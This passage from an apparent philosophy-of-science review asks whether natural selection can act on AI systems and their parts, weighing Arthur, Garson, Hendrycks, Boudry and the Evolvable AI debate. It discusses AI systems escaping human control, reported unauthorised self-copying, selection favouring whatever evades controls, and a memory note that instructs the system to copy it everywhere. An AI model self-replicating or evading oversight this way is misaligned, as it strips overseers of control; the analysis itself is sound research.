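Synapses don't have this problem, because they don't divide or copy themselves. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), the philosopher Justin Garson argues that selection can act on synapses anyway. He starts from the theory that a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. The theory has trouble with the brain area that helps people recognise written words, because writing is too recent for evolution to have shaped an area for it. Garson therefore lets selection within a lifetime create functions too. On his definition, a trait's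 function is the activity that helped it reproduce more than its rivals or be retained when they were not.

Synapses can meet the second half of this definition. In the theories that Garson draws on, the brain grows far more connections than it needs, partly at random, and then loses many of the less useful ones as they compete with others. This happens in different regions and at different stages of life.

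Francis Crick had complained that talk of selection among synapses would fit almost any theory of neural networks. Garson avoids this objection by separating selection from what he calls neural construction. A synapse that gets stronger because it is often active, without affecting whether other synapses survive, is an example of construction. Selection requires the brain to retain one synapse *over* another in the same population, and the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting.

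Garson uses the same requirement to answer an objection about rocks. On a beach with hard and soft rocks, the hard ones last longer, but nobody thinks rocks have functions. He replies that the rocks aren't a population, because each rock's fate is independent of the others'.

Garson admits that his definition excludes a case Lewontin counted as selection. If two strains of bacteria have unlimited food and don't affect each other, they aren't one population by Garson's definition, so the faster strain's spread isn't selection. The difference would matter in software. If an AI system has room for only 1,000 notes, saving one note can push out another, so the notes compete. With unlimited storage, the same notes might last for different lengths of time without interacting, and this definition would not count that as selection.

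### Arthur's combination lock

Bouchard, Bourrat, Charbonneau and Papale all stretch natural selection to cover more cases. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur instead leaves natural selection as it is and defines a wider process that includes it. His theory applies to any entity with features that can change. The values of the features at a given moment are the entity's state. Cumulative selection acts on the features if:

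1. The features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states last longer than others.
3. The rate of variation doesn't exceed the error threshold.

Arthur uses "cumulative selection" to mean a random search that can build an adaptation out of small changes in a reasonable time. The time is reasonable if it grows more slowly than exponentially with L, the number of small steps the adaptation takes.

He adapts a model from Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander to show that the conditions are sufficient. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with the letters A to Z. It starts on a random sequence and has to reach METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. There is only one lock, and nothing copies it. In each round, a wheel with a wrong letter spins with probability μ, and a wheel with a correct letter spins with probability ν. If each wheel has b letters, a wrong wheel lands on the correct letter with probability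 p = μ/b per round.

Arthur first sets ν to 0, so that correct letters stay in place, and compares two versions of this search with one that keeps no letters. In the unordered version, a correct letter can be kept on any wheel. In the ordered version, a correct letter is kept only once every letter to its left is correct. This version represents cases where each step is viable only after the one before, as in the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time through real words. The times below assume that each round takes one second and that every wrong wheel spins in every round.

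| Search | Expected number of rounds | Time for the 23-letter phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random, keeping nothing | b^L | about 10^25 years |
| Ordered | L/p − (L − 1) | about 10 minutes |
| Unordered | (ln L + γ)/p | about 1.6 minutes |

The random search is slow because all 23 letters have to come right at once, a 1 in b^L chance. In the ordered search, each letter takes 1/p rounds on average, for a total of L/p, and the small correction allows for rounds in which several letters come right together. In the unordered search, every wrong letter can come right in any round, so with d wrong letters left, the next match takes about 1/(dp) rounds. Adding these waits from d = L down to 1 gives the logarithm, where γ is about 0.577. Arthur gives the first two times, and the third follows from his formula.

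Random search fails on long sequences even with a large population. One lock making a billion guesses can find, on average, a sequence of about 6 letters. A billion locks making a billion guesses each can find one of only about 12. This is probably the best argument for the persistence view, because it shows that nearly all the gain comes from keeping partial results, which a single lock can do without reproducing.

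The second condition holds because better states last longer. The lock stays in a state with no correct letters for about 1.7 rounds on average, but stays in one with 22 correct letters for 26 rounds, because only one wheel is still spinning.

### The error threshold as a stand-in for heredity

So far the lock has never lost a correct letter. If it loses them too often, it can't build on them, and the search becomes effectively random. Arthur calls the critical value of ν the error threshold. For the unordered search it is:

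critical ν = μ / ((b − 1)(L − 1))

For the 23-letter phrase, the limit is a rate of 1 in 550. At that rate, each letter is correct about 96% of the time, and the whole phrase is correct a little over a third of the time. The limit gets stricter as the phrase gets longer because there are more letters to lose.

Arthur also derives a limit of about 1 in 23 for the ordered search, and this limit doesn't depend on μ. It can only be an upper bound, because the derivation drops the term for newly matched letters. At that rate, a lock with ten letters in place would lose at least one about every third round and gain another only about once in 40 rounds, so it would have almost no chance of reaching 23.

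Arthur replaces heredity with the threshold. He shows this by treating a population of finches as the entity and the birds' beak sizes as its features. If small beaks are an advantage and chicks resemble their parents, the population moves towards small beaks and stays there. Without that resemblance, the proportions of beak sizes jump around and the population can't keep any gain. Resemblance between parents and offspring is therefore one way to stay below the threshold, and another is for a wheel to stay on its letter.

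Arthur doesn't call what happens in the lock natural selection. He reserves that term for populations that meet Lewontin's conditions, and he is happy for biologists to reserve the word "evolution" for them too. This avoids a dispute about words, but he may be answering a different question from whether natural selection can act inside an AI system.

The lock's problem is also easy, because each correct letter helps by itself and the lock can always reach the full phrase by adding one correct letter at a time. Arthur acknowledges that in a harder case the path may be extremely long or may not exist. In the robot experiment by Fernando and colleagues, where good designs were rare and far apart, hill-climbers that kept their improvements without spreading them did much worse than a population that copied. Persistence can therefore be enough when small improvements lead all the way to the goal,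 but can fall well short otherwise.

A single entity is also more exposed to bad luck. Arthur's conditions assume that it doesn't go extinct, but a random change can destroy it, and then there is no other copy to continue from.

### Sorting that creates nothing new

Many things differ in how long they last but never improve. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica dissolve, leaving quartz that was already in the rock and can form a sandy beach. Similarly, in Neander's "progressive sieve", someone pours beads of different sizes into a cylinder with finer and finer meshes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. Pouring the beads through the last mesh alone would give the same result, even though the process looks like step-by-step selection.

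Arthur agrees that neither case is cumulative selection. The beads don't change, so they don't meet his first condition. Doolittle's selection by survival isn't cumulative either in its simplest form, where the members of a shrinking population neither reproduce nor compete. But real clades gain and lose species over time, and diverse clades probably last longer, so Arthur thinks cumulative selection can act on a clade's diversity.

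Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish selection by survival from sequential selection, in which one system passes through a series of arrangements and stays longest in the stable ones. An AI system that only deletes its worst notes is using selection by survival. If it keeps revising a single note and leaves it alone for longer when it works, the process is closer to sequential selection.

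A different complaint is that Arthur's conditions let in too much. He counts the sex ratio of a single population, and even the training of a neural network by gradient descent. He concedes that "perhaps too many processes" fit, but he lists several that don't:

- The genes of an individual fruit fly don't vary during its life, at least in the idealised case.
- Differences in eye colour that make no difference to survival fail the second condition.
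- A random search keeps nothing, so it fails the third.

This shows that the conditions exclude something, but some odd cases still meet them. Garson retells an example in which a stick floating down a stream catches on a rock, and the backwash it creates then holds it there. The stick's position varies, some positions last longer than others, and it moves only a little at a time. Garson can exclude the stick because it has no rivals, but Arthur seems to have to include it.

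He can reply that cumulative selection need not produce anything impressive. He calls an adaptation complex only if a random search from the same starting point would take unreasonably long to find it. A stick can easily catch on a rock by luck, so there is little to explain. On this reply, meeting the conditions shows only that selection is possible, and how much it has achieved is a separate question.

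### Zhang and Li's defence of reproduction

The most detailed recent criticism is Zhang and Li's *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* (2025). They grant that things which merely persist can undergo a weak form of natural selection, but deny that selection can build complex adaptations, such as eyes, without lines of parents and offspring. Charbonneau and Papale, whom they criticize, both say that it can.

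They go through the proposed examples in turn:

- **Prions** are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold in the same way. Charbonneau said that no lineages form, because a prion supplies no material for the next one. Zhang and Li reply that the old prion gives the new one its shape, which is enough to make it a parent.
- **Animals with their microbes** may lack lineages, as Papale said, but Zhang and Li deny that selection properly acts on the combination. A mutation that kills the host does much less harm to the microbes, which can live elsewhere.
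- **Some fish** release steroids into the water, which influence the sex ratio of the next generation. Charbonneau treated this as memory without inheritance between individuals. But the fish still have parents, and they inherit the ability to respond to the steroids.

Zhang and Li say that no batch of the synthesised bacteria evolved from the one before, because the researcher made each from scratch. The population cannot build adaptations on its own. They compare the population to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by people under the water.

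They conclude that the revised conditions are too liberal, since these bacteria meet them, and also too strict. Suppose a population is half black and half white, and each black individual has three offspring while each white one has one. The next generation is 75% black. This is a clear case of natural selection, but Papale defines memory as similarity between successive states of a population, and these two states are quite different.

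Papale's wording is more open to the charge of being too strict than Charbonneau's. Charbonneau defined memory as the retention of *change* in the mix of types. Selection made the change from 50% to 75%, and the population retains it if later generations start from 75%.

The objection that this view is too liberal is harder to answer for living things. Papale had said that anyone who rules out in advance selection without reproduction bears the burden of proof. Zhang and Li reply that people who want to revise an established theory should first produce a convincing case. Arthur's examples don't quite supply one. Pando's trunks grow from other trunks, and Arthur's third condition holds there because new trunks come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, which looks a lot like inheriting a location. His sex-ratio example also depends on individuals that reproduce. Arthur can say that we can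 validly describe the whole grove or population as well as its members, but cases that involve reproduction can't show that persistence is enough on its own. The lock does show this, in an artificial setting and for an easy problem.

Zhang and Li limit their conclusion to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution requires reproduction. Their objection to the synthetic bacteria is also weaker for software, because a program in an AI system can do the researcher's job of recording which variants did well and making more of them. If that program is part of the system, the system as a whole has the capacity that the bacteria lacked.

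Under the persistence view, a part of an AI system only has to vary, last longer in some states than in others, and change slowly enough to keep what it has gained. A single stored routine that is never copied could qualify, as long as the system keeps editing it and its better versions last longer. A routine that never changes would fail the first condition, and one that the system rewrites from scratch after every task would fail the third. If the lock is a good guide, long routines are also harder to improve this way than short ones, because each edit could spoil more good steps.

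## The view that the conditions are met by degrees and that the selector matters

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats populations as more or less Darwinian in several respects, whereas the copying view and the persistence view each set a test that a part of an AI system either passes or fails. For example, a library of stored routines might copy its contents very accurately but contain hardly any variation. Philosophers and biologists who apply this idea to AI add that the results of selection depend heavily on who or what does the selecting, which Lewontin's conditions don't specify.

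### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith places each evolving population in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the ways populations can differ. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich discuss four of these dimensions in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025).

Fidelity is how closely copies resemble their originals. Evolution needs it to be high but not perfect, because perfect copying produces no new variants. A cell copying its DNA initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair lower the rate to one in 10 billion or less in cells with nuclei. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so new variants in software come mostly from edits. If a language model rewrites a 20-step routine and keeps each step intact with probability 0.99, the whole routine survives about 82% of the time, compared with about 12% if the probability is 0.9.

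Smoothness is a property of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map of all possible designs in which height represents fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change to a design changes its fitness only slightly, so a population can improve gradually. A rugged landscape has sharp peaks and troughs, and a small change can ruin a good design. Arthur's combination lock has a smooth landscape because each correct letter helps by itself.

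Success can also depend more or less on an individual's own features. A routine may spread because it works well, or because the retrieval program happens to list it near the top. If list position determines which routines spread, improving a routine won't help it spread. One could test this by shuffling the list and checking whether the same routines still spread.

Reproductive specialisation is high when only some of a body's cells can contribute to the next generation. In most animals, these are the germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, and the other cells die with the body. An AI system has something similar if it starts every subagent from one saved template and discards the subagents after use. An edit to the template affects all later subagents, but anything a subagent acquires during its task is lost when it is discarded.

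Paradigm cases of natural selection have high but imperfect fidelity, a fairly smooth landscape, specialised reproduction and plenty of variation. Boudry and Friederich contrast them with several marginal cases:

- Slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells, or between one generation and the next.
- Cells multiply as an animal grows, but differences in fitness don't determine which of them survive.
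- Empires grow at different rates because of differences between them, but they have no clear moments of reproduction.
- Most computer viruses spread at different rates, but they don't mutate or recombine, so no new variants appear.

These populations are marginal for different reasons, and one can't add up their positions to get a single score. The viruses copy themselves very accurately, but that can't make up for a lack of new variants. An empire changes all the time but has nothing that clearly counts as offspring. Circuits that grow stronger during training may resemble empires in this respect.

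### Competition between whole AI systems

Hendrycks's argument, which prompted Boudry and Friederich's paper, is about competition between whole AI systems. He expects companies to give their AI agents different goals and constraints, which supplies variation. He also expects companies to copy designs that do well and abandon others, which supplies retention and differences in fitness. As AI development speeds up, many generations could pass in a few minutes, giving natural selection ample opportunity to change the population.

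Hendrycks then argues that the agents best at spreading will be selfish. He compares a rule against breaking the law with a rule against getting caught breaking it. An agent with the looser rule can do everything the other agent can, and can also break the law when this is useful and nobody will notice. Companies that insist on the stricter rule may lose business to companies that don't. A careful developer can't solve this problem alone, because a less careful rival can still produce the agent that spreads.

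In Hendrycks's account, people would keep choosing which agents to use, at least at first, so selection wouldn't require agents that copy themselves on their own. But he expects competition to limit people's choices. Later, as AI systems develop their successors, he expects people to lose influence even over which traits pass to the next generation.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that it is a paradigm case of natural selection or that selection must therefore produce selfish systems.

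Part of their reason is that engineers create new variants with foresight. Aircraft designers use trial and error, but they also understand aerodynamics and can predict the effects of many changes. They sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas paradigm cases of evolution mostly involve small changes. An AI system that improves itself could also use foresight.

AI developers also borrow improvements from one another. Biologists call the transfer of traits between members of the same generation horizontal transmission, as opposed to vertical transmission from parents to offspring. Horizontal transmission is common among bacteria, which can take up genes from unrelated cells. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as such sharing mixes lines of descent.

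Suppose four stored routines run 1, 2, 3 and 4 checks. Each leaves one copy, but the system gives every copy the four checks of the best routine, so the average number of checks rises from 2.5 to 4. In the Price equation, the covariance term, which represents selection, is 0 because each routine leaves the same number of copies. The transmission term accounts for the whole increase of 1.5. A copy's number of checks no longer depends on its own parent's, so heritability is 0, and no variation is left for another round of selection.

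Counting checks instead of routines changes the result. The fourth check has spread from one routine to all four because the system selected the routine that contained it. This is replication by Fernando and colleagues' standard. So sharing can weaken selection among routines while allowing their smaller pieces to reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who or what selects. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who deliberately choose animals for particular traits. He then discussed people who change a breed unintentionally by favouring certain animals, and after that, selection in nature. Lewontin's conditions can hold in all three cases, but the results differ. Many breeders have favoured obedient dogs and kept aggressive ones from reproducing, which is the opposite of selecting for selfishness.

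They judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes and regains control over its reproduction. At the time of their paper, AI systems counted as domesticated because people decided which ones to develop, approve and release. This was true even when developers used trial and error or an evolutionary algorithm to improve a system.

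They conclude that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection will occur, then draws conclusions about selfishness that fit only blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses the winners. They add that one can always describe cocker spaniel genes as manipulating people into copying them, but that the breeders' taste for floppy ears explains the same facts better.

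Boudry and Friederich point out that this reply doesn't show that domesticated AI would be safe. An army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction. Hendrycks could also answer that a breeder who would go out of business by choosing docile systems has little choice. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether competition leaves developers free to select for the traits they want.

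Selection would not necessarily become blind if an AI system escaped human control, since an intelligent system might plan its own evolution. The biological precedent for such an escape is also mixed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, yet some populations have gone feral.

### Breeders and ecosystems

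In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two biologists and an AI researcher) define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". By this definition, a single system could be evolvable because its prompts or tools evolve, even if nobody copies the system as a whole.

They also distinguish a breeder setting, where people choose what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, where selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

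Boudry's essay in reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes several of their examples. It explains that developers already improve prompts and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection. This is breeding, because people define the benchmarks. By contrast, in Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs, the programs compete for memory and processing time, and nobody sets a goal for them. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites that exploited other parasites, although people kept the world inside a closed environment.

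The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It selects a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests it on coding problems. The changes can improve the system's ability to write further versions. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem setting. Boudry disagrees because people set the coding benchmarks, and performance on them largely determines which agents leave offspring.

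A dog breeder both chooses the standard and applies it, and so can reject a puppy for a reason that wasn't on any list. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people choose the standard but a program applies it to each new agent, and the program doesn't check for anything its designers forgot to include.

Müller and colleagues also argue that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders have mostly selected traits that don't affect their ability to control the animals' reproduction. A sheep with better wool, for example, is no harder to keep in a field. AI developers select for greater cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. If the controls are imperfect, selection will also favour whatever gets around them, much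 as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry replied that for decades developers have selected chess programs for greater ability without making them harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that greater ability must bring a desire for power, but it is less reassuring about an agent that can edit its own files or start copies of itself. A chess program can't do either, and Boudry and Friederich say in their joint paper that it has no conception of what it is or how people trained it.

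The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. A company may prefer docile systems, while a social media platform rewards those that hold users' attention and a criminal prefers those that evade filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He argues that having many selectors with different preferences may make it less likely that a single selfish type takes over.

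### The letters of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the original paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be dangerous but thought the paper overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding could go wrong. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by behaviour instead of by inner workings, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

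Suppose a flaw appears in one task out of every 10,000. A version with this flaw has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks without showing it. If the developer then makes many copies, which carry out a million tasks between them, the flaw will appear about 100 times.

In a further response, Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agreed that this carries some risk but pointed out that breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The precedent is real, but a breeder can't quickly make a million identical copies of a promising dog, as a developer can with an AI system.

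In their reply, the authors also said that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions and had exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability. A system that copies itself without heritable variation has only the same place in Godfrey-Smith's scheme as most computer viruses.

The sides also disagreed about caution. Müller and colleagues argued that the possible collapse of society justifies acting before scientists are certain. Boudry objected that precaution often means giving up a technology's benefits without counting that loss, although he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Neither argument establishes how far current systems meet the conditions for selection.

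### Looking for an evolutionary loop

A second letter asked how regulators could tell when a system had become evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, found the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. They proposed checking each AI agent, together with the software around it, for a "functional evolutionary loop". The assessment would cover at least five properties:

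- The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass on their features.
- Rewriting, further training, merging or self-modification creates new variants.
- Rewards, benchmarks, popularity or survival favour some variants over others.
- The system can act on its environment, for example through a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

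The first four properties correspond to reproduction and Lewontin's three conditions. Access to the environment instead affects how much harm an evolving system could do. A system with no internet connection could still have selection among the notes in its memory.

Rana and Singh's main example involves parts within one AI agent, Continual Harness, which can revise its prompt, subagents, skills and memory during a single continuous run. They see this as a reason to examine the software around a model as well as the model itself.

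They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory or tool came from. They also want explicit limits on release. Agents couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant. Tests would check that shutdown works in unfamiliar conditions.

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but don't set a minimum level of variation or fidelity at which a system becomes evolvable. Their lineage records would make such measurements possible. If a record links each routine to its parent, one can calculate heritability. Records of which routines the system copied would then show how strongly each trait affected fitness.

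### From whole systems to their parts

The idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian applies to parts of a system as well as to whole systems. Boudry's later essay unintentionally gives a reason to study the parts. He argues that a deployed language model has no evolutionary interest in deceiving people, because success at deception doesn't affect how many copies it leaves. In support, he quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems struggling to survive. If Drexler is right, an argument against selection among whole systems doesn't necessarily rule out selection among their components. A stored routine may have the kind of feedback loop that Boudry finds missing, if its results determine whether the system copies it.

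Hendrycks's account of competition applies less easily to notes in an AI system's memory. The notes usually belong to one owner, who doesn't have to loosen a rule in one note because another has a looser rule. The owner can also change the evaluator for all the notes at once. This also weakens the worry about many selectors, but doesn't remove it. An AI system may retrieve notes by how closely they match a task and delete them by age, so that different qualities determine whether a note is used and whether it is kept.

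The evaluator does not need much foresight either. One system might ask a language model to read each note and predict whether it will be useful. Another might delete the notes it retrieves least often. The deletion program resembles the people Darwin described who changed a breed without meaning to, except that nobody looks at the individual notes. Its designer chose the rule but may never have thought about which notes it would favour over thousands of rounds.

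Parts could also come to have some influence over their own copying. For example, a note might end with an instruction to add the same note to every new memory file. If the system follows the instruction, the note spreads because of that instruction, even if the evaluator would have scored the note poorly. This would be a small step from a breeder setting towards an ecosystem setting, without anything leaving the owner's computer.

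If such a note damages the system badly enough, the owter may shut the system down, and the note then disappears along with every other part. Genes on the same chromosome and cells in the same body share a fate in a similar way. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how living things store and transmit information from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. An AI system comes closer to being such a unit when its parts can last only if the whole system lasts.

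But shared fate affects the parts only when the system succeeds or fails as a whole, and copying inside it can happen much more often. Suppose one in 10,000 routines in the library is a variant that leaves 1% more copies per round than the others. After 1,000 rounds, the variant would make up about 68% of the library. At one round a minute, this would take about 17 hours, and the owner may not have reviewed the system by then.

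Easy copying therefore helps supply the many generations that Boudry and Friederich say a truly Darwinian story about deception needs. They say it also needs deception to increase in small steps, and designers to fail to select against those increases. Whether deception or anything else harmful would spread depends on what the evaluator rewards, and researchers have tested what happens when it rewards the wrong thing.

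### A routine and a subagent compared

Two made-up but realistic populations show that parts of one system can occupy very different positions in Darwinian space. The first is a library of routines written in plain language. After each task, a language model writes new versions of the routines that scored well, and the evaluator deletes those that scored badly. The second is a set of 50 subagents that run the same model with the same instruction on different pieces of a task. The system collects their results and then discards the subagents. The positions in the table are rough estimates.

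| Dimension | Library of routines | Group of subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of heritable variation | High, because rewriting keeps adding new versions | Almost none, because all start with the same weights and instruction |
| Fidelity of copying | Moderate, depending on how much each rewrite changes | Nearly perfect |
| Smoothness of the landscape | Fairly smooth if most small changes in wording have small effects | Unknown, because there are no variants to compare |
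| Dependence of success on own features | High if scores follow results, lower if position on a list matters | Low, because the subagents differ mainly in the pieces of work they receive |
| Reproductive specialisation | Low, because the routine that does the work also gives rise to new versions | High, because only the saved model and instruction can produce later subagents |

Selection can't act on the subagents because they have no differences to pass on, even though their accurate copying and specialised reproduction resemble those of a paradigm case. Selection can change the library, although it looks less like a population of animals, provided that rewriting preserves enough of what made the successful routines work.

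A small change to the control program would bring the subagents much closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions. Suppose the program gave each subagent a slightly different instruction, tested them all on the same task, and used the most successful instructions to start the next group. Selection could then act on the instructions, even though every subagent still ran on the same weights.

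## Do the weights and circuits of a learning network qualify?

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A training program runs examples through the network and calculates its loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

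new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Most programs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the method "stochastic", and repeat the step thousands or millions of times.

Suppose a network had a single weight, w, and a loss of (w − 3)². If w starts at 0, the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.6 and the second moves it to 1.08. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so the steps get shorter as the loss falls.

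The large population of weights in a real network comes close to meeting two of Lewontin's conditions. The weights vary, and each keeps most of its value from one step to the next, which is a little like inheritance. But they don't differ in fitness, because every weight survives every step and training copies none of them. In the Price equation, each weight's relative fitness is therefore 1, the covariance term is 0, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change in the average weight. Fitness is also equal if we treat each state of the whole network as the parent of the next state, because every parent then has exactly one offspring.

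### Is gradient descent cumulative selection?

Arthur's conditions don't require a population. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, he applies them to a whole network, with its weights as the features that vary. Random batches make the weights vary. Good settings last longer than poor ones because their gradients are smaller. A small learning rate keeps the changes below the error threshold. He concludes that gradient descent performs cumulative selection on the weights.

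The comparison works best for the learning rate. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 1.1 would move the weight from 0 to 6.6, which is 20% further from the target than before, and every later step would add another 20% to the distance. So the learning rate has a limit above which the network can't build on its progress, and Arthur's combination lock has a similar limit. The weight moves away from its target because it overshoots, though, whereas the lock loses correct letters by chance.

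Random variation is a bigger problem. The one-weight example has no randomness, and the weight still approaches 3. The lock's wheels spin at random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change every weight before it changes any of them. In a network with a million weights, a small step in a random direction that happens to lower the loss lowers it, on average, by only about 0.08% as much as a step of the same length down the gradient.

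Bad settings don't always change quickly either. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the unit does nothing, but gradient descent doesn't change its incoming weights because their gradient is zero.

Arthur himself says that not all learning is cumulative selection, pointing out that nobody learns French by speaking random gibberish to French people until they reply. Gradient descent seems to me closer to learning French from a teacher who corrects every word.

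Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, so the direction of the changes matters less for them than the lack of copying and of differences in fitness. Gradient descent therefore fits both sets of conditions poorly, for different reasons.

### Learning rules written as selection

A mathematical argument seems to point the other way. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating and several other methods from the Price equation. They all take the same form:

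change = M × f + b + noise

Here f is the force, or how steeply performance rises with the parameters. M is the metric, which rescales the step in each direction. The bias, b, covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps.

Frank begins with a population of alternative parameter settings, each with its own frequency. The Price equation's covariance term then equals the slope of fitness on the parameter (f) multiplied by the parameter's variance (M). Next, he narrows the population until all its members have practically the same setting. The slope becomes a gradient, and the variance shrinks towards zero, so something else must replace it as the metric. In gradient descent, this is the learning rate.

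Suppose three routines have trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Fitness rises with the trait at a slope of 0.5, and the variance of the trait is 2/3, so the average trait value rises by 1/3. Now suppose a single weight has a value of 2, performance rises with the weight at a slope of 0.5, and the learning rate is 2/3. The weight also rises by 1/3, but this change involves no variants or copies, whereas the routine with a value of 3 left three times as many copies as the routine with a value of 1.

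Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and describes it as a notation for dividing up change. On his account, the same formula applies whether population frequencies or something else sets the slope and metric. Finding out which is true of a given system requires looking at how it works.

The choice of population also determines which term of the equation contains the change. With the network's own weights as the population, all the change from gradient descent was in the transmission term. In Frank's derivation, the change is in the selection term because he starts with a population of alternative networks, which don't have to exist for the algebra to work.

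He does something similar with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients. He treats the network's successive states as a population spread over time instead of space. This helps explain how Adam estimates the shape of the loss, but the states can't compete with each other because they never exist at the same time.

The shared mathematics can still be useful. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that some processes of learning and evolution are functionally equivalent. They apply results about learning networks to evolution, for example to ask how natural selection might organise development so that later adaptation becomes easier. Results can carry over between equivalent processes even if only one of them involves reproduction.

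### Competition between circles

Training may also make larger patterns of weights compete. The clearest evidence comes from modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. By default, each network represented each number as a list of 128 adjustable values.

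Networks that master the task arrange the numbers in circles. In one circle, consecutive numbers are next to each other. In another they are two places apart, in another three, and so on, which gives 29 circles. The lists start out random, so they contain a faint trace of every circle, all of similar strength. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each circle, which they call its signal, throughout training. At the end, three to five circles had strong signals and the rest had almost vanished.

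Which circles survived was partly predictable. Ding and colleagues trained about 50 networks from each of 10 random starting lists, varying everything else, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a circle's initial signal and how often it survived. They then ran the kind of causal test that separates selection from drift, changing the initial signal of one circle and leaving the others alone. The circle survived nearly every time if they made its signal much stronger than the rest, and rarely if they made it much weaker.

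They also trained a classifier to predict survival from a circle's initial signal and early growth, with an accuracy of 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than the intervention, because when three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle would die would be right 83% to 90% of the time, unless the test sample contained extra survivors.

The circles seem to compete. The usual training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a circle fades unless the gradient keeps rebuilding it. Without weight decay, all the circles survived and the network failed to generalise to new sums. Fewer circles survived as weight decay increased, and more survived when the lists of values were longer. This fits Garson's requirement that members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting.

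But a circle's value to the network also depends on which other circles are present. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it couldn't do the task. With two circles it still made large errors, and with three its loss fell almost to zero.

Nothing in these experiments suggests that circles reproduce. Ding and colleagues first tried to describe the signals with a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. The fit was close, but the model had too many adjustable parameters, and its predictions soon became unstable. A simpler linear equation worked well. In the ecological equations, every term in a species' growth is multiplied by its current population, so an extinct species stays extinct. In the linear equation, a constant or the other circles can make a circle's signal grow from zero. In some runs, training did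 bring back circles that had started with almost no signal.

Training also can't produce a thirtieth circle, because all 29 are there from the start. It amplifies some existing patterns and eliminates others, much as in Edelman's account of neuronal groups.

Later work suggests that the result isn't limited to one network design. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, also solves modular addition with a small set of circles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which studies how the learning rule affects the solution, compared two networks trained on a clock of 31 numbers. Both relied on a few circles, but one spread its reliance over more of them. So the training method may influence how many circles survive as well as which ones. It isn't clear how far this applies to large language models,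 whose competing patterns are much harder to identify. Ding and colleagues chose modular addition because researchers already knew what to look for.

### Replacing the least useful units

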